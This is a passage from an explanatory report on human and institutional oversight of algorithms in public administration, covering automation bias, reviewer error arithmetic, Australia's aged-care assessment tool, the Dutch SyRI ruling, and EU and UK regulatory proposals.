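| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | Any nominal human role is enough to escape the rule |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People tend to overrule the system in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and the usual ingredients do not reliably help |

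The counts cover only the documents Green found by searching, and ten of those concern American criminal risk scores or a single child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, so they do not describe laws worldwide. The three approaches are still easy to recognise in newer laws. Green points out that the first approach does not address many of the most criticised systems, because an official already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare.

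### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong. It takes two forms. A caseworker makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the software raised no alert, and an error of commission when she acts on a false alert even though the file in front of her contradicts it.

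Police in London showed the second form during trials of live facial recognition. According to research that Green cites, officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Experts are vulnerable too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

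Explanations do not reliably fix this, and a clear one can make a wrong answer more convincing. The EDPS also describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a short, readable explanation.

American judges often make the opposite mistake. Many courts give them a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear, and judges frequently overrule a recommendation to release someone. Green counts this as harmful discretion. That is partly a value judgement, since a judge who detains more people may worry more about crime. Green also reports that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

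Human review does sometimes work. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff overruled many of the algorithm's errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites other cases in which operators caught a machine's mistakes, but calls the research as a whole mixed. A legislator therefore can't count on review to work.

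### Why checking can be harder than predicting

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. An organisation installs a machine because it does a job better than the worker, then asks the same worker to check the machine's work. Green applies this to prediction. If a welfare officer is worse than the software at telling which applications contain errors, she is badly placed to spot the software's mistakes, particularly if she can't see how it reached its score.

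Some arithmetic shows how demanding the task is. Take a yes-or-no decision, and let $e$ be the share of cases that the software gets wrong. The reviewer overrules a share $h$ of the wrong results, which is good, and a share $f$ of the right ones, which is not. The share of wrong decisions after review is

$$e(1-h) + (1-e)f$$

Review reduces the number of errors only if $eh$ is larger than $(1-e)f$, or in other words if

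$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong results and mistakenly overturns 4% of right ones. With poor software that gets 300 of 1,000 cases wrong, she corrects 180 and spoils 28, which leaves 148 errors, about half the original number. With better software that gets only 50 cases wrong, she corrects 30 and spoils 38, which leaves 58 errors, more than if she had not intervened, although she is as skilled as before. To improve on the better software, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong result as a right one.

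A reviewer is therefore most useful where the software is poor, which is also where an agency has the least reason to use the software. But the formula gives every error equal weight. A reviewer who prevents one wrongful eviction but causes three unnecessary phone calls has probably done well.

The same reasoning applies to how often reviewers agree with a system. An external audit of VioGén, which scores the risk of domestic violence in Spain, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. The officers may approve whatever they see, but a perfect reviewer would also agree 95% of the time if the software were wrong in 5% of cases. Some regulators' guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the review is empty. Such agreement is a reason to look more closely, but judging the review requires finding out when reviewers overruled the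 system and whether they were right to.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers correct a discriminatory system. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes to simulate work. They also received money and chose how much to give back, which simulated repaying a loan.

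The researchers then trained random forests, models that combine many simple decision trees, to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality. In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of them, 460 worked without AI, 474 with the fair version and 477 with the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. Those with AI knew which version they had, and the researchers warned users of the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

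The professionals did not follow either version closely, and they were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

Yet the advice changed whom the professionals chose. Professionals without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared among those advised by the fair version, while those advised by the generic version, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic version also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair version did not remove bias by nationality.

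People seldom followed the system's advice, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But reviewers who often reject a system's advice can still pass on its bias, because a weak influence that always pushes in the same direction can shift the results for a whole group. The professionals' own preferences also mattered just as much with AI as without it, so the reviewers added their biases to the machine's instead of cancelling them out.

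These results may not apply to a welfare office. The researchers paid participants for choosing good performers, not for being fair, and the generic models were more accurate in the researchers' tests, at about 91% to 92% compared with 84.5%. Participants who wanted to earn more therefore had little reason to correct those models. Officials also have legal duties and more complete files. The advice in the experiment was a grade with a plus or minus for each characteristic, whereas a language model can produce fluent paragraphs supporting its recommendation.

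In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. A public agency could fix the last two problems fairly cheaply.

### Who gets the blame

Green also argues that human review makes poor systems seem acceptable. An agency can praise its software as more objective than its staff, then answer critics by saying that staff make the final decision. When something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame, even if managers chose the system and a company built it.

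Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required judges to use discretion and to see a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have given him the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, which is what worried the court. The court could reply that a score may carry a little weight without deciding a case, but somebody would then have to establish how much, and judges often can't tell. In experiments, risk scores lead judges, law students and others to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without noticing.

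A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how blame for an AI system's error can shift to the people who use it. Police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly incorrect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, who had investigated badly but had not decided to buy the tool.

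These cases show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is or whether legislators would have rejected the systems if nobody had promised them a human reviewer. Green's argument is strongest as advice to legislators that adding a reviewer is not enough to make a system safe if it is too unreliable to use without one.

### What reviewers need to do the job

One reply to Green is that most reviewers have worked under bad conditions. Sterz and colleagues propose that a reviewer can reduce risks only if they can change the result, know enough about the system and the case, can concentrate and carry out a decision, and want to prevent harm. The EDPS adopts a similar list and adds what an employer must provide, including enough time, relevant expertise, training that covers past failures, and authority to overrule without fear of punishment.

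In two government systems, working conditions undermined human review. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that put unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers could formally change the group, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared questions from above, which left advisers without real authority. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, staff had the responsibility and authority to check debt notices. Many approved the notices without a proper review because their managers wanted speed and their targets rewarded volume.

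Better design can help. An agency can ask reviewers to reach a preliminary decision before seeing the software's advice, which Green agrees has improved results in experiments. It can also have a second person check important cases. Airports use software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into real luggage scans, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits office could similarly mix known wrong recommendations into its caseload to keep reviewers alert and measure how many errors they catch.

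Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The set contains the right answer with a probability chosen in advance. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, people choose more accurately this way. But the guarantee depends on new cases resembling old ones. Also, no person looks at the cases with a single answer, so those would legally be solely automated decisions.

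All of this takes time. A caseworker who decides every case herself before looking at the software's advice does all her previous work and then has to review the advice too. Agencies often buy such software to save staff time, so they will be tempted to drop the conditions that make review work. Training also has limits. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's advice.

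### Should the model contain the human judgement?

Another reply accepts that late review is unreliable and concludes that designers should put human judgement into the model from the start. Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, makes this argument in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?* He uses the example of officers looking for a suspicious white van. The van alone tells them little, so they also consider the time, the place and how the driver behaves. Santoro argues that clues regular enough to guide people can also be put into the model, which will then apply them consistently.

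The argument is persuasive for recurring patterns, though Santoro supports it with examples rather than data. The approach can't help with a circumstance that the designers did not foresee or that the form has no box for. Australia has tried something similar on a large scale to decide how much help older people receive at home.

### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Since November 2025, assessors who visit older people have had to enter the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool's algorithm as rules-based, meaning it applies fixed rules to the answers. The Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports eight levels of funding, from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. If the algorithm places someone one level too low, that person loses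 between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

To build the tool, experts estimated how much support different answers implied, so it did contain human judgement. The best method would have been to assess many people, record the care they received and see which amounts led to good results, but no public evidence shows that the government did this. The government then removed the assessors' power to overrule the tool, against expert advice, because it wanted consistent results for thousands of people. Lynda Henderson, who had helped to design the tool, felt "fury" at how the government was using it. By April 2026 about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment.

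SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains that assessors help to prepare a support plan and approve certain services, but only within the limits the algorithm sets. They can't override its result on eligibility, funding or priority, even if they think it is clinically wrong. Since no person makes those three decisions, the tool is not a decision-support system for them.

Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on 26 October 2026. He found that the health department had run the aged care assessment system unreasonably, as Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports. He also doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created. He made ten recommendations, including a change in the law to let assessors overrule the algorithm. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls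 elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays the Guardian's coverage, adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. A power to overrule would help only if assessors are competent to use it.

The report did not settle whether the algorithm's results are accurate. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) had recorded criticism of this limit when the inquiry began, and the Ombudsman has now called for an independent clinical evaluation. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. That is a serious failure if their account is accurate. But complaints can't replace a clinical evaluation, because people complain when they receive too little support but usually don't when they receive too much.

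The government expects to open a new route in January 2027 for reviewing decisions in exceptional circumstances, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), and ministers have promised the results of an independent review in the first half of that year. A Senate committee has gone further, calling in an interim report for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can overrule the tool, as Yesil (2026) reported in late November in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has already passed a bill to allow this and that the government is blocking it in the lower house.

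In Australia, a qualified assessor can visit someone at home, see that the algorithm's result is wrong, and be unable to correct it. This doesn't prove that assessors would be more accurate than the algorithm. They might mostly raise people's funding, because they meet the families who need help and not the others in the queue. The department could find out by letting assessors overrule the algorithm with written reasons, and then comparing how people fare.

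The Ombudsman and Green disagree less than they appear to. The Ombudsman wants people misjudged by the system to have a remedy. Green objects to treating that remedy as proof that the system is fit for use. A government can give assessors the power to overrule the algorithm and still be required to show separately that it works.

### Which questions never reach a reviewer

A reviewer is good at handling facts the software doesn't have. Suppose a system flags a benefit claim because of a large payment into the applicant's bank account, and the applicant explains that it was insurance money after a fire. A reviewer can check the insurer's letter and close the case in minutes. Even if such corrections hardly change the overall error rate, the applicant has talked to someone who could do something about the problem.

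Other errors never reach the reviewer. Officials who look only at the cases the software flags won't see the ones it missed. They also can't see patterns that exist only across many cases. No single file in Amsterdam's pilot, for example, would have shown that Smart Check wrongly flagged women more often than men. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who check individual results, people who monitor the whole system, and people who enforce the rules, because each group needs different information and powers.

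The most political choices come even earlier. The Amsterdam staff who handled Smart Check's cases had no say in its fairness measure, and they could not decide how many people the city should investigate or whether it should use an algorithm at all. Green would require agencies to justify these choices publicly and get them approved before using a system.

General policy advice may have no reviewer in the usual sense. A minister can reject every pandemic plan that a system like RHEA proposes, so the formal power to overrule is complete. But the experiments on human review concern individual cases, in which researchers can often check who was right. A minister who rejects a plan gets no such check and, unless someone else has examined the predictor, has little basis for judging the plan except the system's own forecast.

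## Who can oversee from outside, and what powers do they need?

A minister who doubts an AI system's forecast, or a claimant who doubts their score, needs someone else to examine it. Most democracies already have bodies that could do this. They differ in what can trigger a review, how much they can see and whether their decisions are binding.

### What the existing bodies can do

Powers vary by country. In Europe the usual arrangement is roughly as follows.

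| Body | What starts an inquiry | What it may see | What it may order | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary committee | Members' own choice of topic | Papers and witnesses it calls for, though ministers may resist | Nothing directly, though parliament can change the law | Individual cases and technical faults |
| Audit office | Its own programme, or a request from parliament | Government records, and suppliers' records where law or contract allows | Nothing; it reports to parliament | Whether a policy's goals are right |
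| Data protection authority | A complaint, a reported breach or its own decision | Personal data and the equipment that processes them | Changes, fines or a ban on processing | Systems that use no personal data |
| Equality authority | A complaint or its own decision | Evidence for a formal inquiry; powers vary widely | Usually little, though it can often support a court case | Discrimination that nobody has the data to measure |
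| Ombudsman | Usually a complaint | The agency's files | Nothing; it recommends | Harm to people who don't complain |
| Court | A claim by someone entitled to sue | What the parties submit or have to disclose | It can annul a decision or set aside rules | Everything outside the case |
| Expert ethics committee | Usually a referral from the agency | What the agency shows it | Nothing | What happens after launch |
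| Citizens' panel | An invitation from government | Briefings and expert witnesses | Usually nothing | Technical faults |
| Journalists and researchers | A tip or a research question | Published material, leaks and what officials release | Nothing | Systems nobody has heard of |

Ethics committees and citizens' panels can start before anyone has spent much money, but they only give advice. A court can bind the government, but it has to wait until somebody sues. Data protection authorities come closest to having all the powers an overseer needs, because EU law lets them investigate on their own initiative, inspect equipment and ban the processing of personal data.

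Data protection authorities have power only over the use of personal data, which limits their oversight of general policy advice. A pandemic model like RHEA works from a region's case counts, so these authorities have little to examine. Ombudsmen rarely get involved, because no individual has received a decision to complain about, and a court may find that nobody is entitled to sue over advice. The remaining bodies can investigate, criticise and recommend, but they can't normally order a change.

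Parliamentary committees can be thorough. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) reports on a 14-month inquiry in which British MPs and peers read over 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, with a law professor as their adviser. Under the remit published by UK Parliament, the committee can demand documents and question witnesses but can't take up individual cases. It is therefore well placed to find gaps in the law, but not to find out whether one council's software wrongly flags women.

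*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) argues that citizens' panels can oversee AI systems even though their members aren't experts, because they don't need to pick accuracy measures or training data. They can decide which values a system should serve and question experts' claims about its effects. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants rival experts to take part, since a single group of advisers could steer the debate. He would also make a panel's decisions binding, because officials could otherwise use the panel to dismiss complaints with little effort.

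### Amsterdam's layers of review

Amsterdam has most of these bodies. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues interviewed 17 civil servants who work with AI there. The city checks parking with camera cars that read number plates. The researchers showed each official a film about an imaginary version of this system that made it easier for residents to object, and asked what obstacles it would face. All 17 worked for the city, so their account of outside reviewers comes from people those reviewers examine.

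The Personal Data Commission must review any planned algorithm that processes personal data or counts as high-risk. It looks at the algorithm's legal basis and proportionality, and at what the city has done about the risks. The officials also mentioned the local and national audit offices, the municipal ombudsman, the courts, and a reporting point for errors that spread from one agency to another. Many of these bodies respond to incidents and can't start an investigation themselves. The Personal Data Commission is an exception because in December 2021 it gained the right to advise the city's executive without being asked.

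Some officials thought that reviewers lacked expertise. They gave the example of a council that had opposed an AI system for welfare applications, which matches the Participation Council's opposition to Smart Check. One of Smart Check's developers felt that the council had not fully grasped the design, despite much effort to explain it. Even if that is true, the council didn't need to understand the model to call the system disproportionate. The Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had more technical knowledge and still approved the system.

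Elected politicians often know too little to debate the systems they commission, even though they answer to voters for them. The developers who have that knowledge don't answer to voters. The officials also said that when a new city government changes a policy, nobody automatically updates the software that still applies the old one. None of the reviewers would routinely catch this.

Journalists who want to examine an AI system themselves may have to wait for records. One official said the staff who handle freedom of information requests were two years behind.

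### SyRI: a court that could stop a system, after six years

SyRI was a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. A group of public agencies could ask the social affairs ministry to combine up to 17 categories of data about people in a chosen area, including their work, debts, housing and benefits. A secret risk model then picked out people to investigate. Agencies used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

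The SyRI legislation took effect in 2014, although the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, and the data protection authority had both criticised it in draft. Civil rights groups sued in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and was therefore not binding. The government did not appeal.

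The judges who ruled on SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system, never saw its risk model. The state had kept the model secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection, and it gave the court no other way to verify how SyRI worked. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they counted the lack of transparency against the state and concluded that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. A court can therefore rule on a system it doesn't understand by counting secrecy against the government, which few other overseers can do.

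The ruling came six years after the rules took effect and almost two years after the groups sued. It did not settle how often SyRI had flagged the wrong people, because nobody had given the court that evidence. Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, claims in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) that judgments against a particular system cannot fix systemic problems. The SyRI ruling partly contradicts this, since it struck down the legal basis of every SyRI project and not just one decision. But in December 2020 the lower house of the Dutch parliament approved a broader bill on sharing data between agencies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI", and the Senate passed it in 2024.

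### West Midlands Police: advice without a veto

In 2019, West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, set up a data ethics committee with the region's elected Police and Crime Commissioner. Analysts bring the committee their plans for predictive tools. Its independent members can recommend that a project go ahead, change or stop, but the chief constable makes the decision. The committee publishes its papers and minutes.

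In 2020 the committee considered a tool to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers had claimed that up to about 75% of the people it flagged would do so. Then they found a mistake in how they had defined the training data, and the corrected figure was below 20%. The committee unanimously refused to support the project in that form, and the police never used the tool in operations.

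The case doesn't show that the committee could stop a project the chief constable was determined to have. The developers found the mistake themselves, and by then few people in the force are likely to have still wanted the tool. The committee's clearer achievement was to publish its papers, which let journalists report both the mistake and the refusal. An advisory body can make it embarrassing to go ahead with a bad system, but only if the force brings it the proposal, tells it the truth and is willing to put up with the embarrassment.

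### Building distrust into oversight

These cases suggest that overseers need checking too. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, bases his proposals for AI oversight on this idea, which he calls "institutionalised distrust". He takes it from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can reasonably trust a democracy because its institutions are designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or dishonest. Elections, courts and divided powers limit the damage such officials can do.

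Laux considers both people who influence an individual decision, such as human reviewers, and people who examine the system or correct its results afterwards, such as auditors. Either group may lack the skill to do the job or have a reason to do it badly. He proposes six principles.

| Principle | What it requires | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that the overseers are competent and that their oversight works | People disagree about what a good result is, especially for fairness |
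| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client | New auditors have less experience of the system |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide, so that one biased or corrupt member matters less | Groups can become polarised or magnify a shared mistake |
| Limited competence of institutions | Several skilled bodies divide the legal powers and check one another | Power may move to a body that knows less |
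| Justiciability and accountability | Affected people can appeal, and negligent overseers may be liable | People can't appeal unless they know what happened |
| Transparency | The public can see how oversight works and how well reviewers perform | Publishing information doesn't make it understandable |

Laux judges that the principles reliably improve overseers' incentives but not their skill. Rotation may even reduce their skill. Laux derived the principles from democratic theory and did not test them, so they are more useful as a checklist for designing an oversight body than as evidence that a particular design works.

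### What an overseer needs

Independence depends on who can remove the overseer and who controls its funding. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission has more legal protection than Amsterdam's Participation Council had, but its budget has stayed frozen at £17.1 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Fixed terms, dismissal only for serious cause and multi-year budgets would make it harder for a government to punish criticism.

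Auditors need access to more than the code. They need case data to calculate how often a system wrongly flags members of each group, and logs to tell when human reviewers overruled it and which version was running. For a policy model, fresh data to test the predictor may be most useful, because of the same problems that made RHEA's own results hard to judge.

Suppliers often hold much of this material. Alfrink and colleagues were told that Amsterdam's purchasing contracts typically last three years, and that the city couldn't add new transparency requirements until the next tender. Purchasing managers sometimes neglected to set conditions on a supplier's technology because they thought they were buying a service. An overseer's right of access therefore has to be in the law or the original contract, because a city that tries to add it after a scandal may have to wait two years.

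Technical competence matters most for questions about how a system performs. Laux points out that an auditor looking for bias in a hospital's system may need statistics more than a medical degree. Deciding whether a city should score benefit applicants at all takes other knowledge, including things benefit recipients know that statisticians usually don't. A small authority could borrow specialists from a shared pool, as long as they don't also work for the system's supplier.

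An overseer also needs the power to stop or change a system, or at least to refer it quickly to someone who can. A politician stopped Smart Check in Amsterdam, and a court stopped SyRI. People still need their benefits when the software is off, so the overseer should be able to suspend one function, such as fraud scoring, while payments continue. The agency should also have a tested way of working without that function.

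If an overseer can only make recommendations, a duty to respond to them gives them some force. The British government has two months to respond to a report like the one from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. In November 2026 it missed that deadline, then replied without committing to the main proposals. This duty would be more useful if the government had to accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons, which a court or parliament could then examine.

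People affected by a system need a way to complain, and someone has to check whether their complaints have a common cause, which an ombudsman who settles cases one by one may miss. Amsterdam's officials described a process that starts with a complaint to civil servants, followed by an objection to an internal committee, then the ombudsman, and finally a judge. They admitted that it was slow, stressful and heavily dependent on paper mail, and that the city could treat people who objected as offenders. One official suggested that if ten people make the same complaint, the city should look for a fault in the system. Alfrink and colleagues include this idea in their model of oversight, which feeds patterns in appeals back to both the developers and the policy-makers.

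### A separate "control" power

Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes a more radical way to make overseers independent. He sets three minimum conditions for a government's own use of AI: the public must know about the systems, legislation must specifically permit their use, and an authority separate from the executive must supervise them. He thinks an agency should not be able to buy a predictive system as casually as it buys word-processing software.

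The model for a separate oversight authority comes from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who wanted a "control" power alongside the legislature, executive and courts. Sun worried that a legislature with the power to censure and impeach officials might use it too often if the president's opponents were in control, and never if his allies were. Taiwan partly adopted his plan in its Control Yuan, which can impeach officials, carry out audits and seek corrective measures. A similar body for AI systems could stop a system, restrict where an agency uses it or order changes to its development, within limits set by law.

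Most countries won't rewrite their constitutions to provide for AI oversight. Bogiatzis-Gibbons therefore suggests an agency whose board includes members from different affected groups. The legislature would appoint the board and could dismiss it only for good cause. This would protect the agency from ministers but not from the legislature. In January 2025, opposition parties with a majority in Taiwan's legislature cut most of the operating funds of the Control Yuan, a constitutional body. An ordinary agency would be at least as vulnerable, so it needs legal protection for its budget as well as its board.

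### What European rules provide

As adopted in 2024, Article 77 of the EU's AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain the documentation the Act requires for listed high-risk systems when they need it for their work. If the documents don't show whether somebody has broken the law, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, to organise a technical test of the system. Article 77 does not itself let the rights body suspend the system.

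The EU intended the Article 77 power to be usable from August 2026, but most of the documents it covers are required by duties that the Digital Omnibus has postponed to December 2027. Until then, rights bodies may be entitled to see documents that nobody is required to write. In its November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission also wanted rights bodies to request documents through the market surveillance authority. That could spare them arguments with companies, but it would make them dependent on another regulator. Article 77 does not give access to ordinary policy models, which are not on the Act's list of high-risk systems.

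The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, has a treaty with a wider scope. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers public authorities' use of AI where it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This could include using AI for general policy advice. Article 26 requires each state to have at least one effective, independent and impartial oversight mechanism with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. But the treaty leaves each state to choose the body and its exact powers, and binds only states that ratify it. The UK signed in 2024, but in November 2026 campaigners were still asking the government to ratify it.

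### The British dispute over a single regulator

In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister, concluded that Britain's existing regulators had to adapt to AI but that a new AI regulator was not needed (ITPro, *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*). At least 13 British regulators now have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly. When several of them gave evidence in February 2026, they asked for closer cooperation and more money, and warned that new legal powers alone would not be enough. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection authority, said that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation" (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, 2026).

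The Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed in its September report. It found that no single body coordinates the regulators, which leaves gaps where people can be harmed and have no remedy. According to Mondaq, the committee also said that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. The MPs and peers want an AI Bill and a single independent body set up by law. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes this body as a central contact point for concerns about AI, with power to write codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions.

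In June, Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, argued for common principles that existing regulators would apply, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation (Hansard, 2026). Writing as lawyers who advise businesses, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn in *AI & Human Rights* that a single regulator may apply the same approach everywhere and know too little about fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

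Overseeing a benefits office requires different expertise from overseeing a hospital. But 13 regulators would struggle to hire 13 good teams of machine-learning specialists, and a person harmed by software may not know which regulator to contact. A central body could run the testing laboratory and receive complaints, while sector regulators judge what the results mean in their field. The number of regulators matters less than their powers, because merging regulators that cannot test a system before release will not enable them to do so.

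In November 2026, a House of Commons committee called for a regulator that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and prohibit deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator would be separate from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, which has no legal powers and relies on developers' cooperation. The proposal is mainly about the most advanced AI models, so it might do little about an old scoring model in a council's benefits office.

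Later that month the government answered the Joint Committee on Human Rights without committing to an AI Bill or a statutory oversight body, and said it would keep the current rules under review, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Soon afterwards Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for independent experts to check how AI developers manage risks, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents this as a response to fears of losing control of advanced AI. A committee of ministers is part of the executive, so it can't provide external oversight of the executive, though it may coordinate policy well.

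### Delay, cost, capture and unelected experts

Oversight takes time, and a delayed system may be a good one. Suppose, to invent an example, that a system helps 100 people a month if it works and wrongs 400 a month if it is faulty, and that each person counts equally. Let $p$ be the probability that it is faulty. Pausing it for a month is better if

$$400p > 100(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ is above 0.2. An overseer who had to prove the fault first would leave the system running even when it was as likely as not to be harming people. One who paused every system over a 5% suspicion would do more harm than good. A short suspension that lapses unless the overseer produces further evidence is a reasonable compromise. Emergencies need something different, since nobody can spend three months examining a pandemic model in the middle of an outbreak. An outside body can examine the predictor beforehand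 and then check only the new data.

Cost is a good reason to inspect some systems less closely than others. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that governments use thousands of algorithms, many of them unimportant, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights would put fewer demands on low-risk systems. Somebody outside the agency should check how it classifies its systems, because it can save money by calling a dangerous one low-risk. Better complaint handling, published papers and access clauses in contracts are much cheaper than a new regulator.

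Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the people it is supposed to oversee. An auditor may want repeat business from a supplier, and a regulator's staff may hope to work for one. Rotating overseers, having them decide in groups and letting more than one body investigate all make capture harder. But a new overseer can be captured too, and a powerful one is a more valuable target. A single national regulator would therefore be safer if courts, audit offices and journalists still had enough information to contradict it.

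The objection about unelected experts is partly right, because statisticians have no special authority to decide how many wrongful investigations a city should accept. The Commons committee's proposal addresses this by having ministers who answer to Parliament decide which risks are acceptable, while the AI Security Institute supplies evidence and the regulator enforces the limits. A city could divide the work in the same way. If an unelected overseer in Amsterdam had been able to send the choice of Smart Check's fairness measure to the elected council, and delay the system until the council voted, elected politicians would have had more control than they did.

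## Who should approve a system before it is used?

Under prior approval, an agency may not use a system until another body has approved it. An overseer can delay a system until elected politicians vote on it only if a rule requires such approval.

### Why the moment before use matters

Stopping a system is harder once an agency depends on it. By then, the staff who did the work by hand have left or moved to other jobs, the supplier has a multi-year contract, and the budget already includes the savings.

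Suppose a benefits office finds that its software does €200,000 more harm than good each year. The contract has three years left, so stopping now would avoid €600,000 of net harm. If cancelling the contract and rehiring caseworkers would cost €800,000, the office has a sensible reason to keep software it should never have bought. It might keep the software even if stopping would be better overall, because the office would pay the cost of stopping while people on benefits suffer most of the harm.

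People know least about a system before anyone has used it. Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, did well in internal tests but disappointed in the live pilot. Approval before use can't replace later checks, but the approval stage is the best time to ask whether an agency should have a system at all.

A system's goals are set before it is used. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, distinguishes administrative errors, such as bad data or poor calibration, from political ones, such as never deciding openly how to weigh efficiency against equity. Residents complain to politicians after they see the results, but by then the designers have built the trade-off into the system. An expert reviewer can catch the administrative errors, but correcting the political ones requires someone with the authority to choose the goals.

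### Green's two stages

Green, whose survey found little evidence that human reviewers can do what the law expects of them, proposes a two-stage procedure for high-stakes systems. The agency first publishes a written justification for using the algorithm. The public or a democratically accountable body then reviews the justification, and the agency must wait for approval before using the algorithm.

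The justification begins by ruling out uses that no improvement in accuracy could make acceptable. Green cites campaigners who put facial recognition and predictive policing in this category. Others would disagree, so the decision about which uses to rule out has to be political. Several American cities have made that decision by banning police use of these tools.

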